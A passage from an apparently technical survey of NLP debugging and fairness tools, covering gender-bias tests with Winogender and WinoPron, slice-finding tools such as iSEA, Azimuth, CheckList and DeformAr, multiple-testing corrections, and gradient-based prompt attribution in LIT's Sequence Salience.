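The published percentages limit b and c to a few possible values. With 24 pairs, b − c must be 20 − 9 = 11, and c can't exceed 4 because only four "he" versions were wrong. If c is 0, 11 pairs favour "he" and none favours "she", which gives p = 0.001. If c is 4, the split is 15 to 4 and p = 0.02. Chance is an unlikely explanation in either case.

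This assumes the pairs are independent, which they may not be. If the slice includes both the "customer" and the "someone" version of each template, the model will probably treat them alike. Counting each occupation once would be safer and would roughly halve the numbers. A split of 6 to 0 gives p = 0.03, but 8 to 2 gives p = 0.11, so the evidence could be weaker than the 46-point gap suggests.

Users who make their own swaps can also introduce grammatical errors. "Her" corresponds to both "him" and "his", so a simple replacement rule can't turn every "her" into the right masculine form. Replacing "he" or "she" with "they" often requires changing the verb form too.

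### From constructed sentences to ordinary text

The session provides fairly good evidence that this model handled "he" and "she" differently in these sentences. It does not measure how large the disparity is in ordinary text, where a name or an earlier sentence often identifies the person's gender and a pronoun may have more than two candidate referents.

*Collecting a Large-Scale Gender Bias Dataset for Coreference Resolution and Machine Translation* looks for the same problem in natural text. It describes 108,000 real sentences with stereotypical or non-stereotypical roles, such as female nurses and male dancers. All the models tested relied too heavily on stereotypes, so the pattern isn't confined to artificial sentences, although these results don't include a figure for the model in LIT. Real sentences are also harder to control, because changing a pronoun may make them incoherent. *Mind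 the GAP* uses Wikipedia passages that contain an ambiguous pronoun and two names of the same gender. These passages are a good general test of coreference, but the pronoun's gender can't favour either name.

For each occupation, Rudinger and colleagues compared the older systems' preference for female pronouns with the share of workers who were women and with how often a large collection of web news treated the occupation as female. The rule-based system's preference had a correlation of 0.55 with the workforce share and 0.87 with the news statistics. The system had direct access to the news statistics, so they are a plausible cause of its preference. For managers, the two statistics differed widely. In the US, 38.5% of managers were women, but only 5.18% of mentions in the news collection were female, and none of the three systems linked a female pronoun to a manager.

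Changing how a model is trained is a stronger test of what causes its bias. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, introduced a similar set of sentences called WinoBias. Three systems scored an average of 21.1 F1 points higher on stereotypical sentences than on anti-stereotypical ones. Adding training examples with the genders swapped, together with an existing method for removing gender associations from word embeddings, eliminated the gap with little effect on standard benchmark scores. This suggests that the systems' training data and embeddings caused the gap, though the combined result doesn't show how much each contributed. The LIT session doesn't include retraining, but Wexler and Tenney suggest that an analysis like it could lead a developer to try MinDiff, a training method that penalises differences in a model's scores between groups.

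How much harm gender bias does depends on what the coreference model is used for. If recruitment software used it to extract work experience from letters of reference, an applicant could lose credit for her work because the model failed to link "she" to "engineer". The same error might not matter in a tool that sorts sports articles by topic.

### WinoPron and the limits of templates

Rudinger and colleagues acknowledged from the start that their sentences can show that a system is biased but not that it is unbiased. In *WinoPron*, Gautam, Steuer and colleagues (2024) found further problems with the sentences. Of the 120 templates, 89 use subject forms such as "he", 27 possessives such as "his" and only four object forms such as "him". Some pairs of templates differ before the pronoun, although only the ending is supposed to determine the answer, and 17% need rewording to work with singular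 "they".

Their replacement, WinoPron, has 360 templates, divided equally among the three forms. It also adds the newer pronoun "xe", for a total of 1,440 sentences. An independent annotator judged that 98.2% of the instances had a single, correct referent. All nine models tested scored lower on WinoPron than on Winogender, by an average of ten F1 points. Part of this drop comes from corrected mistakes, and part from WinoPron having more of the pronoun forms that models find hard. One coreference system got almost every "xe" wrong. Object forms were difficult even for the best models. FLAN-T5-xl, a general language model from Google, scored 94.3% on subject forms but 81.9% on object forms.

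These faults affect the comparison of "he" and "she" in LIT less, because both pronouns appear in the same templates. They have a greater effect on comparisons between occupation and participant answers, which depend on the two templates being parallel. Since so few templates contain "him", the LIT result is mainly about "he" and "she".

Gautam and colleagues also propose a way to separate bias from inability. Suppose a model resolves both "mechanic" templates correctly with "he", so it can evidently do the task. If it then links "she" to the customer in both templates, they count this as a negative bias between "she" and "mechanic". If it links "she" to the mechanic both times, they count this as a positive bias.

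The method needs a baseline, however. A model that picked between the two people at random would get both templates right a quarter of the time with any given pronoun. With four pronouns, it would succeed with at least one on 1 − (3/4)⁴, or 68%, of template pairs. It would then appear biased about half the time with each of the other pronouns. Some of the biases found this way may therefore be noise.

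Gautam and colleagues used the method on two sizes of SpanBERT and found that biases often differed between forms of the same pronoun. The smaller model had a positive bias between "manager" and "them" but a negative one between "manager" and "their". They conclude that each grammatical form has its own biases. But "them" and "their" appear in different sentences, so the difference may not come from the pronoun's form alone. Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that one set of templates per occupation is a small sample and that small rewordings that keep the meaning can change the results of such tests.

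Rudinger and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. Gautam and colleagues thank Rudinger and her co-author Benjamin Van Durme in their acknowledgements, and repeat the original warning that the test can't prove the absence of bias.

More sentences per occupation would reduce noise and the effect of wording. Hugging Face hosts a dataset in the same format with about 3,000 sentences, each listed with the share of women in that occupation in 2019. A developer could load it into LIT and slice it the same way.

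### What attribution adds to a bias probe

Tenney and colleagues use no salience map in this session, but a user could consult one to choose the next edit. Suppose a map for the link between "he" and "technician" gave "technician" a high score and "pay with cash" a score near zero. The model might be ignoring the context. The user could test this by changing "pay with cash" to "repair the printer", which makes the technician the right answer. If the probability of the link hardly changed, that would support the hypothesis.

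Any model must use a pronoun to resolve it, so a high score for "he" is not evidence of bias. Using the "she" sentence instead of zeros as the baseline for integrated gradients, in order to isolate gender, reveals no more than running the model on both sentences. Every other word has the same embedding in both sentences and so scores zero, which leaves the pronoun with the whole change in the output.

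A stereotype is also an interaction between a pronoun and an occupation, which one score per word cannot record. Four runs of the model can measure it. If s is the probability that the model links the pronoun to the occupation, then

Interaction = [s(mechanic, he) − s(mechanic, she)] − [s(nurse, he) − s(nurse, she)]

Suppose the four probabilities, in that order, are 0.9, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8. The interaction is 0.5 − (−0.3) = 0.8, so the effect of the pronoun depends heavily on the job. If a model gave "she" a probability 0.3 lower than "he" for both jobs, the interaction would be zero. A developer would need to average over many sentences, each of which suits both jobs.

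### Separate thresholds for each group

Version 0.4 of LIT introduced a way to adjust a classifier's decisions when groups get different results. A binary classifier returns a probability, and the threshold is the level at which that probability becomes a "yes". According to Google PAIR, users can set a separate threshold for each group, or have LIT search for the best thresholds under a fairness constraint. Two of the available constraints are:

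- **Demographic parity:** the share of all cases that get a "yes" is the same in each group.
- **Equal opportunity:** among the cases where "yes" is correct, the share that get a "yes" is the same in each group.

The two can conflict when "yes" is correct more often in one group than in another. For example, a classifier might select job applications from two groups of 100 people, with 50 suitable applicants in group A and 20 in group B.

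| Thresholds chosen for | Group | Suitable people selected | Unsuitable people selected | Share of group selected | Share of suitable people selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | A | 40 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 45% | 80% |
| Equal opportunity | B | 16 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 24% | 80% |
| Demographic parity | A | 40 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 45% | 80% |
| Demographic parity | B | 19 of 20 | 26 of 80 | 45% | 95% |

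The first pair of thresholds gives suitable people in both groups the same chance of being selected, but selects far fewer people from group B. Lowering group B's threshold equalises the overall selection rates, but suitable people in group B then have a better chance than those in group A, and the classifier selects 18 more unsuitable people. Even a perfect classifier would violate demographic parity, because it would select 50 people from one group and 20 from the other. The right criterion depends partly on whether "suitable" is a fair label. If past discrimination influenced who counted as suitable, equal opportunity would preserve its effects.

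The same terms apply to the LIT result if we treat "Does the pronoun refer to the occupation?" as a yes-or-no question. The gap between 83% and 37.5% then violates equal opportunity. For every occupation, Winogender has one template where the answer is yes and one where it is no, so "yes" is correct equally often for both pronouns, and a perfect model would satisfy both criteria.

Lowering the threshold for "she" would close the gap, but the model would link "she" to the occupation more often even when the participant was the right answer. The model would be no better at using the context. A threshold chosen from about 24 sentences would also be imprecise, so a developer should check it on sentences not used to choose it.

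## iSEA, Azimuth and DeformAr: tools that point to weak slices

In the sessions on negation and gender bias, someone had to think of searching for "not", or of comparing "he" with "she", before there was a slice to measure. Errudite's hand-written queries have the same limit, because a user who must define every slice finds only the failures they already suspect. They could miss that a classifier does badly on questions without a verb, for example, or on tweets about one politician.

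Three open-source tools suggest slices to the user. iSEA searches for words that occur in examples with a high error rate. Azimuth attaches ready-made tags to examples, such as one for sentences without a verb, and shows the accuracy for each tag. DeformAr applies a similar idea to named-entity recognition, the task of finding names in a text and sorting them into types such as person and location. Each has some of the three operations:

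| Tool | Attribution | Slices | Counterfactual edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| iSEA | SHAP scores, added up over a slice | found by automatic search, or defined by the user | none |
| Azimuth | gradient-based salience maps and word clouds | ready-made tags, plus filters | automatic typos and punctuation changes |
| DeformAr | none | filters on measurements of single words | none |

Researchers at New York University and Salesforce Research developed iSEA. The software company ServiceNow built Azimuth for internal use and made it open source in April 2022 (Gauthier-Melançon, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2022). Because the papers on both tools date from 2022, they can't show whether the tools are still maintained. Developers can check the code repositories for recent changes before relying on either. DeformAr is newer. Younes (2025) presents it in a doctoral thesis at the University of Sussex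 as two open-source packages, with several follow-up studies in progress.

### How iSEA searches for weak slices

iSEA treats the search for weak slices as a classification problem of its own, in which the thing to predict is whether the model will be wrong. As *iSEA* sets out, the search has six steps:

1. Run the model on a test set, and label each example 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right.
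2. Train a random forest to predict these labels from the words and short phrases in each text. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each of which asks a series of yes-or-no questions such as "Does the text contain 'island'?" iSEA allows at most three questions in a row (a depth of 3), which keeps training fast.
3. Discard every word that did not help the forest. Fewer than 500 usually remain.
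4. Turn the remaining words into rules, such as "contains 'island'", singly and in combination, and calculate the error rate of each resulting slice.
5. Keep the rules that cover at least 5% of the data and have an above-average error rate.
6. Calculate a p-value for the difference between the slice's error rate and the overall one. Also calculate a 95% confidence interval by bootstrapping, which means measuring the error rate again on many random resamples of the slice.

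The tool also tests general properties such as text length, which it divides into low, medium and high at the 10th and 90th percentiles. It never defines a slice by the absence of a word, on the grounds that such rules are hard to interpret or act on.

Every slice therefore comes with a short description. The iSEA team considers this an advantage over LIT, where users can collect examples similar to a chosen one but must read them to find out what they share.

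The 5% threshold excludes tiny slices but also hides rare failures. In a test set of 2,000 short texts, a word must appear in at least 100 of them to define a slice. Only very common words tend to appear that often, so the list may omit a name that the model always gets wrong.

Once the user selects a slice, iSEA shows which words influenced the predictions there. It starts from SHAP, which estimates each word's Shapley value for a chosen class, and keeps only the three words with the largest scores in each text. For each word t it then counts

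positive count of t = number of texts in the slice where t has a SHAP score above 0

negative count of t = number of texts in the slice where t has a SHAP score below 0

and draws the two counts as bars pointing up and down. A word with a tall upward bar often pushed the model towards the class. The bars do not show how strong the push was, and a word that always came fourth would not appear at all.

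They also combine right and wrong predictions. Suppose "awful" pushes 80 reviews towards a negative label, and 75 of them really are negative. The tall bar would make "awful" look important to a user looking for errors, even though the word nearly always helps. The user would need separate counts for right and wrong predictions to see this.

### False discoveries among hundreds of rules

A search through hundreds of slices will find some that look weak by chance. Suppose 400 words are common enough to define a slice, and none of them is related to the model's errors. A test with a 5% false-positive rate will still flag about 400 × 0.05 = 20 of them as weak.

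If a model's average error rate is 20%, one expects 20 errors in a slice of 100 examples. Chance alone would produce 28 or more about 3% of the time, so a slice with 28 errors would count as significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. The user would see an error rate of 28% against an average of 20% and could probably think of a reason for the difference.

Even when some slices really are weak, the test lists them alongside false positives. If 10 of the 400 words mark weak slices and the test detects eight of them, it will also flag about 20 of the other 390. Roughly 70% of the flagged words would then be false positives.

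The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. The p-value would have to be below 0.05 ÷ 400 = 0.000125, and a slice of 100 examples would need 37 errors to pass. This nearly eliminates false discoveries but misses many real weaknesses. Other methods tolerate a small share of false discoveries in the list, say q = 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

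p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k ÷ m) × q

and accepts the first k results. With 400 tests, the tenth smallest p-value would have to be no more than 0.00125, which is ten times as lenient as Bonferroni.

Slices overlap, however, so their tests are not independent. In *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018), which introduced an earlier tool called Slice Finder, the tool flagged 14,065 married people and 12,463 husbands in census data as separate problem slices, although nearly every husband must also be in the married group. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure allows for any kind of overlap by dividing the threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. For 400 tests, this sum is about 6.6.

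iSEA's procedure includes no correction of this kind. Slice Finder's developers considered one necessary, and compared Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg with a third method, alpha-investing. That method starts with a budget of acceptable error, spends some on each test and earns some back with each discovery. They favoured it because Slice Finder tests the most promising slices early, while the budget is still large.

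Correcting for 400 tests would still be too lenient for iSEA, because it chooses the words and calculates their p-values on the same examples. The random forest keeps words that occur with errors in this particular test set, including those that do so by chance. The bootstrap interval has the same flaw, since it resamples the examples that made the slice look bad.

Testing on fresh data avoids this. *SubROC* (2025), which searches for groups on which a two-class classifier performs unusually, splits the data into a search part and a test part. It compares each group it finds with 1,000 random subsets of the test part of the same size and class balance, so a group does not stand out merely because it is small or contains more of one class. It then applies the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction.

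An iSEA user could do much the same by hand, running the search on half of the test set, picking the ten most interesting rules, and measuring those on the other half. They would then have to correct for only ten tests, which makes the Bonferroni threshold 0.005. The drawback is that each slice has half as many examples.

### From a weak slice to a possible cause

The iSEA paper illustrates the tool with two invented users working on real models and data. One, a developer called Alice, has trained DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) to judge entailment on government documents from MultiNLI. The model is 80% accurate on that genre but only 72% on travel writing.

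The top word in iSEA's list is "island". Alice finds that only 15 training examples contain it, and that most of the errors in the slice occur when the model predicts "neutral". The shortage of examples could explain the errors, but the sentences suggest other causes. In one, the model may not have linked a "botanical estate" with "many flowers". In another, it may have lacked the information that the Greek island of Milos is not in Africa. A third required linking a "financial center" with banks, and "financial" occurs more than 1,000 times in the training data.

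So Alice has found a group of difficult sentences through the word "island", but not the reason they are difficult. She decides to train the model further on geography. An easier first step would be to replace "island" with "town" wherever the label stays the same and see whether the errors disappear. iSEA can't edit inputs, so she would need another program for this.

The other invented user, a product manager called Bob, examines a RoBERTa model that classifies the sentiment of tweets. Its training tweets date from 2013 to 2016 and its test tweets from 2017. One weak slice consists of tweets containing the word "isis". SHAP scores show that the word pushes the model towards a negative label, but several of these tweets only pass on news and are labelled neutral. In another weak slice, the tweets contain "kim jong un", a name absent from the training data, and the model tends to predict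 "neutral".

The "isis" case is the more convincing of the two because the attribution fits the type of error. If the word makes the model too negative, its errors should be on neutral tweets. Replacing "ISIS" with the name of another organisation in those tweets would test this directly.

Bob also compares tweets containing female, male, and plural or non-binary pronouns. The error rate is highest for the female group, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the team concludes that there is no significant difference. However, intervals can overlap even when a difference is significant. For example, error rates of 24% and 30%, each with a margin of 4 points, have overlapping intervals, but the margin for their difference is only 5.7 points, so the 6-point gap would be significant. The slices also contain different tweets, so swapping the pronouns within each tweet, as in the Winogender test,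 would give a fairer comparison.

The team then interviewed three research engineers who specialise in language processing. Each spent 45 minutes with the tool, analysing the same tweet classifier while thinking aloud. All three completed the task and spent most of their time reading individual tweets and SHAP scores. Two named the list of discovered rules among the most useful features, and two noticed possible mistakes in the dataset's labels.

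One engineer found some rules hard to interpret, such as those containing prepositions. The team replies that "from" and "after" can mark place and time, but concedes that other prepositions may be noise. The search method is likely to produce such rules because prepositions easily pass the 5% threshold and the method does not correct for chance. The interviews did not compare the tool with another, and the team acknowledges that three people are too few to generalise from.

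iSEA works only for classification, and its rules ignore word order. A review that says a novel is not the author's best falls into the same slice for "not" as one that praises it as a book not to miss.

### CheckList and invariance tests

Another way to find unexpected failures is to start from a list of skills that any language model should have. Ribeiro et al. (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced CheckList, a method and software package that borrows this approach from software testing. The user works through skills such as handling negation or recognising names, and writes up to three types of test for each:

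- A **minimum functionality test** is a set of simple labelled examples. The template "I [negation] [positive verb] the [thing]" produces hundreds of sentences like "I didn't love the food", all of which should be negative.
- An **invariance test** makes a change that should not matter and checks that the prediction stays the same. Replacing one city's name with another should not alter the sentiment of a tweet.
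- A **directional expectation test** makes a change with a known effect. Adding a negative phrase should not make the predicted sentiment more positive.

Invariance and directional tests need no labels, as *Beyond Accuracy* points out, so a developer can run them on any text users have sent. Passing invariance tests proves little, however, because a classifier that predicts "positive" for every text would pass them all.

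Ribeiro and his co-authors tried CheckList with a team responsible for a commercial sentiment model. The team had already tested the model extensively, but still found new bugs it could act on. In a separate experiment, practitioners who used CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs. This experiment had a comparison group, so it is better evidence than the interviews for Errudite or iSEA, although a count of bugs does not show how serious they were.

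CheckList relies on the user to think of the skills to test. Azimuth automates part of this work by running a fixed set of invariance tests on every example in the dataset.

### Smart tags and word clouds in Azimuth

Azimuth is for text classifiers. Its main feature is the smart tag, a label it gives an example according to a fixed rule. Some rules depend only on the text, such as whether it has fewer than three tokens or lacks a verb. Others use sentence embeddings to find the most similar examples in the rest of the data. Others depend on the model, such as whether changing the punctuation alters its prediction. The opening screen lists the accuracy for each tag and each class, and clicking on a row opens its examples.

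These tags can pick out patterns that iSEA would miss. For example, "has no verb" describes a whole sentence, so a search for individual words would not find it. However, Azimuth can only find weaknesses for which its developers or the user have already written a rule.

Azimuth computes a gradient-based salience map for each example and combines the maps for a slice into two word clouds. One shows the most salient words when the model was right and the other shows them when it was wrong, whereas iSEA's bars don't separate the two cases.

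Gauthier-Melançon and colleagues give an example from a classifier that sorts questions by what the user wants. For questions about whether a restaurant accepts reservations, the plural "reservations" dominated the word cloud for correct predictions, and the model made mistakes when the question used the singular "reservation". They take this as a sign that the model relies on the exact form of the word. Changing the singular to the plural in the failed questions, and the reverse in the successful ones, would test this in a few minutes.

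### An intent classifier with 94% accuracy

The reservation example comes from a case study of a DistilBERT model trained on CLINC-OOS, a dataset of short requests to a digital assistant. Each request belongs to one of 150 classes, called intents, or to a class for requests outside the assistant's scope. The model correctly classified 99.2% of the training examples and 93.9% of the validation examples, which it had not seen in training.

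Between 22% and 25% of the invariance tests failed when typos were added. Suppose each validation example gets one typo and 25% of the predictions change. The model was originally wrong on only 6% of the examples, so at least 19% must have gone from right to wrong. Accuracy on the misspelt text would then be between 69% and 81%. People often make such mistakes when typing to an assistant on a phone, so the model may be considerably less accurate in use than the 94% it scored on the validation examples.

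Salience maps helped to show which misspelt words caused the errors. The model failed on requests about lost luggage when the typo was in "luggage", and on requests to redeem rewards when it was in "rewards". A person would still recognise either word, but the model splits a misspelt word into different tokens, and it seems to rely mostly on that one word to identify these intents.

The smart tags also revealed large differences in accuracy:

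| Examples | Accuracy compared with the validation average |
|---|---|
| More than 15 tokens | about 3% higher |
| Fewer than three tokens | about 5% lower |
| No verb | 10% to 12% lower |
| No similar example in the training data | about 10% lower |
| Prediction changes with punctuation | about 20% lower |
| Similar examples belong to other classes | about 25% lower |

Two of the largest gaps are partly a result of how the tags work. If a new comma changes the prediction, the model must be wrong either with the comma or without it. A group of such examples will therefore contain more errors than average even if the original punctuation caused none of them, so the 20% gap does not show that it did. The tag is still a good way to find requests where a small edit can change the model's prediction. Only about 2% of the punctuation changes altered a prediction, so this problem is also much rarer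 than the one with typos.

The tag for conflicting neighbours has a similar bias, because it depends on the example's own label. If an annotator gave a request the wrong label, its neighbours will have a different one, and a model that classifies it correctly will be marked wrong. So the tag can also help find bad labels. Gauthier-Melançon and colleagues used it, together with the tag for examples that have no close neighbour, to find 25 mislabelled examples in the training data and 18 in the validation data. Four of the 43 had the label "change accent" where "change account" was meant.

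Other conflicts came from overlap between classes. "How do I ask about the weather in Chinese" belongs to "translate", but the model chose "weather". A request for a restaurant in a particular city belongs to "travel suggestion", although "restaurant suggestion" is also a class. Relabelling would not fix such cases, and Gauthier-Melançon and colleagues suggest that a model able to assign several labels might suit them better.

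The case study also shows how a rule applied to the model's output can change the errors. The rule rejects a request as out of scope when the model's confidence is below 0.5. It reduced predictions of a wrong intent from 5.8% of examples to 1.6%, but wrong rejections rose from 0.3% to 7.7%, and accuracy fell to 90.7%. This may still be an improvement in a product where acting on the wrong intent does real damage, such as cancelling the wrong booking, and a wrong rejection only annoys users by asking them to rephrase. The model was also underconfident, with confidence never above 90%, so a lower threshold would probably have rejected fewer correct predictions.

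Azimuth's tables have the same multiple-testing problem as iSEA's list. If each of the 150 intents had 20 validation examples and the model were equally good at all of them, about four intents would still have an accuracy of 80% or less by chance. A developer trying to fix the worst intents would spend part of their time on these.

### Following the "travel time" error

One error in the case study shows how attribution and similar examples work together. A request that mentioned "travel time" had the label "distance", but the model predicted "travel alert", with a confidence of 41%. The investigation went as follows:

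1. The example had a tag saying that no training example was close to it.
2. The salience map highlighted "travel" and "time".
3. The most similar training examples did belong to "distance", but none of them contained "travel".
4. The training examples that did contain "travel" belonged mostly to "travel alert", followed by "travel notification" and "vaccines".

The model probably learned to associate "travel" with alerts because none of its training questions about distance contained the word. Gauthier-Melançon and colleagues propose adding training examples about travel time to the "distance" class.

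The explanation is plausible, and it relies on both the salience map, which shows that the model attended to "travel", and the training data, which shows why the word was misleading. But this evidence is correlational. To test it, a developer could replace "travel time" with "driving time" and run the model again. If the prediction changed to "distance", the word "travel" would be a likely cause. If it stayed the same, "time" or the rest of the sentence would be worth checking.

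After retraining, the developer should test the repair on new questions about travel time and check that real requests for travel alerts are not now being classified as "distance". The 0.5 threshold would have kept the original travel alert prediction, at 41%, from reaching the user, but the system would then have rejected an ordinary question.

Gauthier-Melançon and colleagues leave social bias out of their method and call this an important gap. Azimuth has no built-in test for it, although they note that some of the same techniques could be used to test for it. Users can add their own invariance tests, so a developer could write one that swaps "he" and "she" or replaces one group of names with another. The developer would then have to judge for each task whether the swap should leave the model's prediction unchanged.

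### DeformAr: a label for every token

iSEA and Azimuth both assume that each text has one label. In named-entity recognition, every token has its own. The usual scheme marks the beginning of a name with B, its continuation with I and everything else with O, and adds the type of name:

| | Sara | Khan | visited | New | York | City |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | B-PER | I-PER | O | B-LOC | I-LOC | I-LOC |
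| Predicted | B-PER | I-PER | O | B-LOC | I-LOC | O |

The model labels five of the six tokens correctly but only one of the two names. When researchers score whole names, "New York" counts as a false positive because it is not the correct name, and "New York City" counts as a false negative because the model missed it. A developer also needs to know what kind of mistake occurred. Younes distinguishes names with the wrong boundaries (as here), the wrong type or both, as well as names that the model missed entirely or predicted where there were none.

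Slices change as well. A sentence can contain several right answers and several wrong ones, so DeformAr lets the user filter individual tokens. For each token it records, among other things:

- how many different labels the same word received in the training data
- how many pieces the software split the word into
- the model's confidence in its prediction
- the loss, which is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct label
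- a silhouette score, which measures how well the model's internal representation of the token fits with others of the same label

A token's silhouette score is (b − a) ÷ max(a, b), where a is its average distance to tokens with the same label and b is its average distance to tokens with the nearest other label. The score is close to 1 when the token is much closer to its own group than to any other, and negative when it is closer to another group. The user can select points on a plot of one measurement and see where they fall on a plot of another.

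Attribution also becomes more complicated, because a salience map explains one output and a 20-token sentence with nine possible labels per token has 180. Younes leaves it out, citing a view that attribution methods do not apply directly to such tasks. This is more a choice than a necessity, since Younes acknowledges that AllenNLP Interpret already offered salience maps for named-entity recognition. A user would have to choose a token and a label first, for instance to see which words made the model classify "Jordan" as a country.

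### Why the Arabic model scored lower

Younes used DeformAr to compare two similar systems. AraBERT, an Arabic version of BERT, learned from the ANERcorp dataset, and the original BERT learned from CoNLL-2003, the standard English benchmark. The Arabic model had seen far more text in its initial training, 77 gigabytes against about 16, yet it did worse at recognising names:

| | Arabic | English |
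|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of predicted names that were correct) | 84.8% | 90.6% |
| Recall (share of actual names found) | 81.8% | 91.9% |
| F1 (combines the two) | 83.3 | 91.3 |

The English dataset is much larger, but size alone does not explain the gap. When Younes cut it to 93,214 tokens, fewer than the Arabic dataset's 150,110, and trained BERT again, the F1 score fell only from 91.3 to 91.1. This is the closest the thesis comes to a controlled experiment, though Younes rightly adds that other differences between the datasets remain.

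The two models also made different mistakes. The Arabic model mostly missed names or got their boundaries wrong, while the English one more often found a name but gave it the wrong type, such as labelling an organisation as a location. More varied examples of names might help the Arabic model, and clearer distinctions between types might help the English one.

Some of the Arabic errors were faults in the data. On a plot of the model's internal representations, Younes noticed a separate cluster of tokens labelled as names that the model had missed. The model's confidence was often above 90%, and the loss was above 7, meaning it gave the dataset's label a probability of less than 0.1%. Many of these tokens were the first words of sentences they had no connection to. Younes traced one of them, a word meaning "brand", to a different sentence in an older version of the dataset. It had apparently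 ended up in the wrong place during an earlier clean-up, still labelled as a person's name. The model had reasonably classified it as not a name.

Other labels broke the dataset's own rules. In one sentence, "Abd" begins a person's name and should be labelled B-PER, but the annotation has I-PER. The model predicted B-PER, and strict scoring counted this as an error. In the training data, the word was labelled I-PER 58 times and B-PER 46 times. Younes calls such a case a "false positive false positive", because the prediction reported as an error is correct.

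Arabic spelling and tokenisation caused further confusion. The software removes the small marks that can distinguish the adjective "Spanish" from the noun "Spain". It also split a word for "Catalan", and the first piece matched the start of "Katanga", a place in the training data. The model labelled that piece as a location.

These examples do not show how much each problem contributes to the eight-point gap. The scoring rules seem to matter little overall, since strict scoring raised F1 to 83.9 for Arabic and 91.6 for English, narrowing the gap by only about 0.3 points. Younes describes some links between data and model behaviour as causal, but the evidence is mainly correlations and individual cases. Because the analysis uses one model and one dataset per language, it also can't separate the effects of Arabic itself from those of ANERcorp.

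Edits could settle some of this. A developer could delete the stray first words and check whether the model's labels for the rest of each sentence change, then add stray words to clean sentences as a control. To test the effect of the faulty labels, the developer could use the existing corrected version of ANERcorp. Scoring the same predictions against it would show how many of the errors are annotation mistakes, and retraining on it would show how many of the model's remaining errors came from training on faulty labels.

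## Debugging prompts to large language models

Large language models have far more outputs to explain than even a model that finds names in text. A developer steers a large language model mainly through its prompt, the text it receives, which may contain instructions, worked examples, whole documents and a user's question. The model replies in free text, and each token of the reply depends on the prompt and the reply so far. A prompt of 1,000 tokens and a reply of 200 give 200,000 pairs of prompt token and reply token, plus about 20,000 pairs within the reply.

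An attribution map with too many token scores is unreadable, and most of the scores concern details that users don't need explained, such as why "the" came before "restaurant". Scores for single tokens are also too fine-grained when users want to study a sentence or a whole worked example.

Slicing also gets harder, because measuring accuracy on a slice requires correct answers, and a developer writing a new prompt may have five test inputs with no agreed answer to any of them. According to *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025), many older attribution methods also need either a known correct answer or a standard answer format, so they suit classification better than open-ended text.

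### Which words of the reply to explain

The simplest solution is to let the user click one token of the reply and see scores for that token alone, as the library described in *Interpreto* (2025) does. But a user who gets a wrong reply has to know which token to click.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, tried to find that token in 926 failures by small Qwen3 models on four standard benchmarks. They looked for the earliest token at which the reply left a correct path, and for a better token that would have kept it there. They then explained the difference between the two:

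Δ = ℓ(wrong token) − ℓ(better token)

Here ℓ is the logit, the raw score a model gives each token before converting the scores into probabilities. A difference of 1 means the model gave the wrong token about 2.7 times the probability of the better one.

In one case, the prompt asked for a Japanese travel itinerary in the style of Shakespeare, without commas. The smallest model began "In the land of thy golden halls" and then wrote a comma, where "and" would also have worked. An explanation of the comma alone would include everything that makes the model continue the sentence at all, but comparing it with "and" removes the influences they share. In that comparison, the word "commas" in the instruction should count strongly against the comma. It did in a larger model but not in the smallest one, which apparently gave the instruction too little weight.

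The method works only when a failure has a clear turning point. For each failure, four language models proposed which token was wrong, and people checked the proposals shared by at least two models. Tan and colleagues kept a case only if replacing that token with a better one led to a correct reply and Δ was above 1. About 196 of the 926 cases remained. These included 41% of the maths failures, about 20% of those in coding and in following instructions, and 17% of those in agent tasks, where prompts averaged 12,374 tokens. The rules were deliberately strict. Looser ones would keep more cases but make it less certain what the scores explain.

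In most of the remaining cases outside maths, a map of scores for the words in the prompt was enough to suggest a reason for the error. Many maths failures stayed unexplained. After writing that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about "1.4", one model ranked 0 above the correct next digit, 1. The model may have used the right numbers but calculated badly, and word scores cannot show whether that happened.

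### Sequence Salience: gradients for a fixed reply

Sequence Salience, the module that Google added to LIT in version 1.1, gives the user more freedom. Tenney, Mullins and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience*, describe a loop with five steps:

1. The user enters a prompt, and the model writes a reply.
2. The user selects any part of the reply, from one token to several sentences.
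3. The software feeds the prompt and the reply back to the model as fixed text. It measures how improbable the selected tokens were and takes the gradient of that number for every earlier token.
4. It adds up the scores within each word, sentence, line or paragraph and displays them as shading.
5. The user edits the prompt, and the model writes a new reply.

The reply has to be fixed because a gradient needs a definite number to start from, and picking one token out of thousands is a jump with no gradient. If T is the set of selected tokens and yₜ is the token at position t, the calculation is:

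L = −Σ log p(yₜ | all the text before yₜ), summed over T

Score of token i = ‖∂L/∂xᵢ‖

Score of a segment = sum of its tokens' scores

The module also offers gradient times input. Both methods need only one run of the model and one gradient calculation, so the tool is fast enough for interactive use. The scored text includes the earlier part of the reply, since that was also input to the model. Users can also replace the reply with text the model did not generate, such as a correct answer. The map then shows estimates of which parts of the prompt would make that answer more or less likely.

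The gradient of −log p shrinks roughly in proportion to 1 − p, so tokens the model was almost sure of contribute very little. A map for a whole sentence therefore mainly reflects the sentence's least predictable words, which may not be the ones the user cares about.

Adding up token scores favours long segments. If a 200-token paragraph scores 0.01 per token and a five-token instruction scores 0.2 per token, the paragraph totals 2.0 and the instruction only 1.0, although each token of the instruction is 20 times as influential. Averaging would correct the length bias but would hide a single decisive word in a long sentence, so it makes sense to check both the sum and the average. With gradient times input, positive and negative scores can also cancel out.

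Tenney and colleagues acknowledge that long segments may look too important. They say this caused no major problem in their own use, partly because short segments such as punctuation did not get high scores. But a bias towards long segments would also give short ones low scores.

### The wrong example in a restaurant prompt

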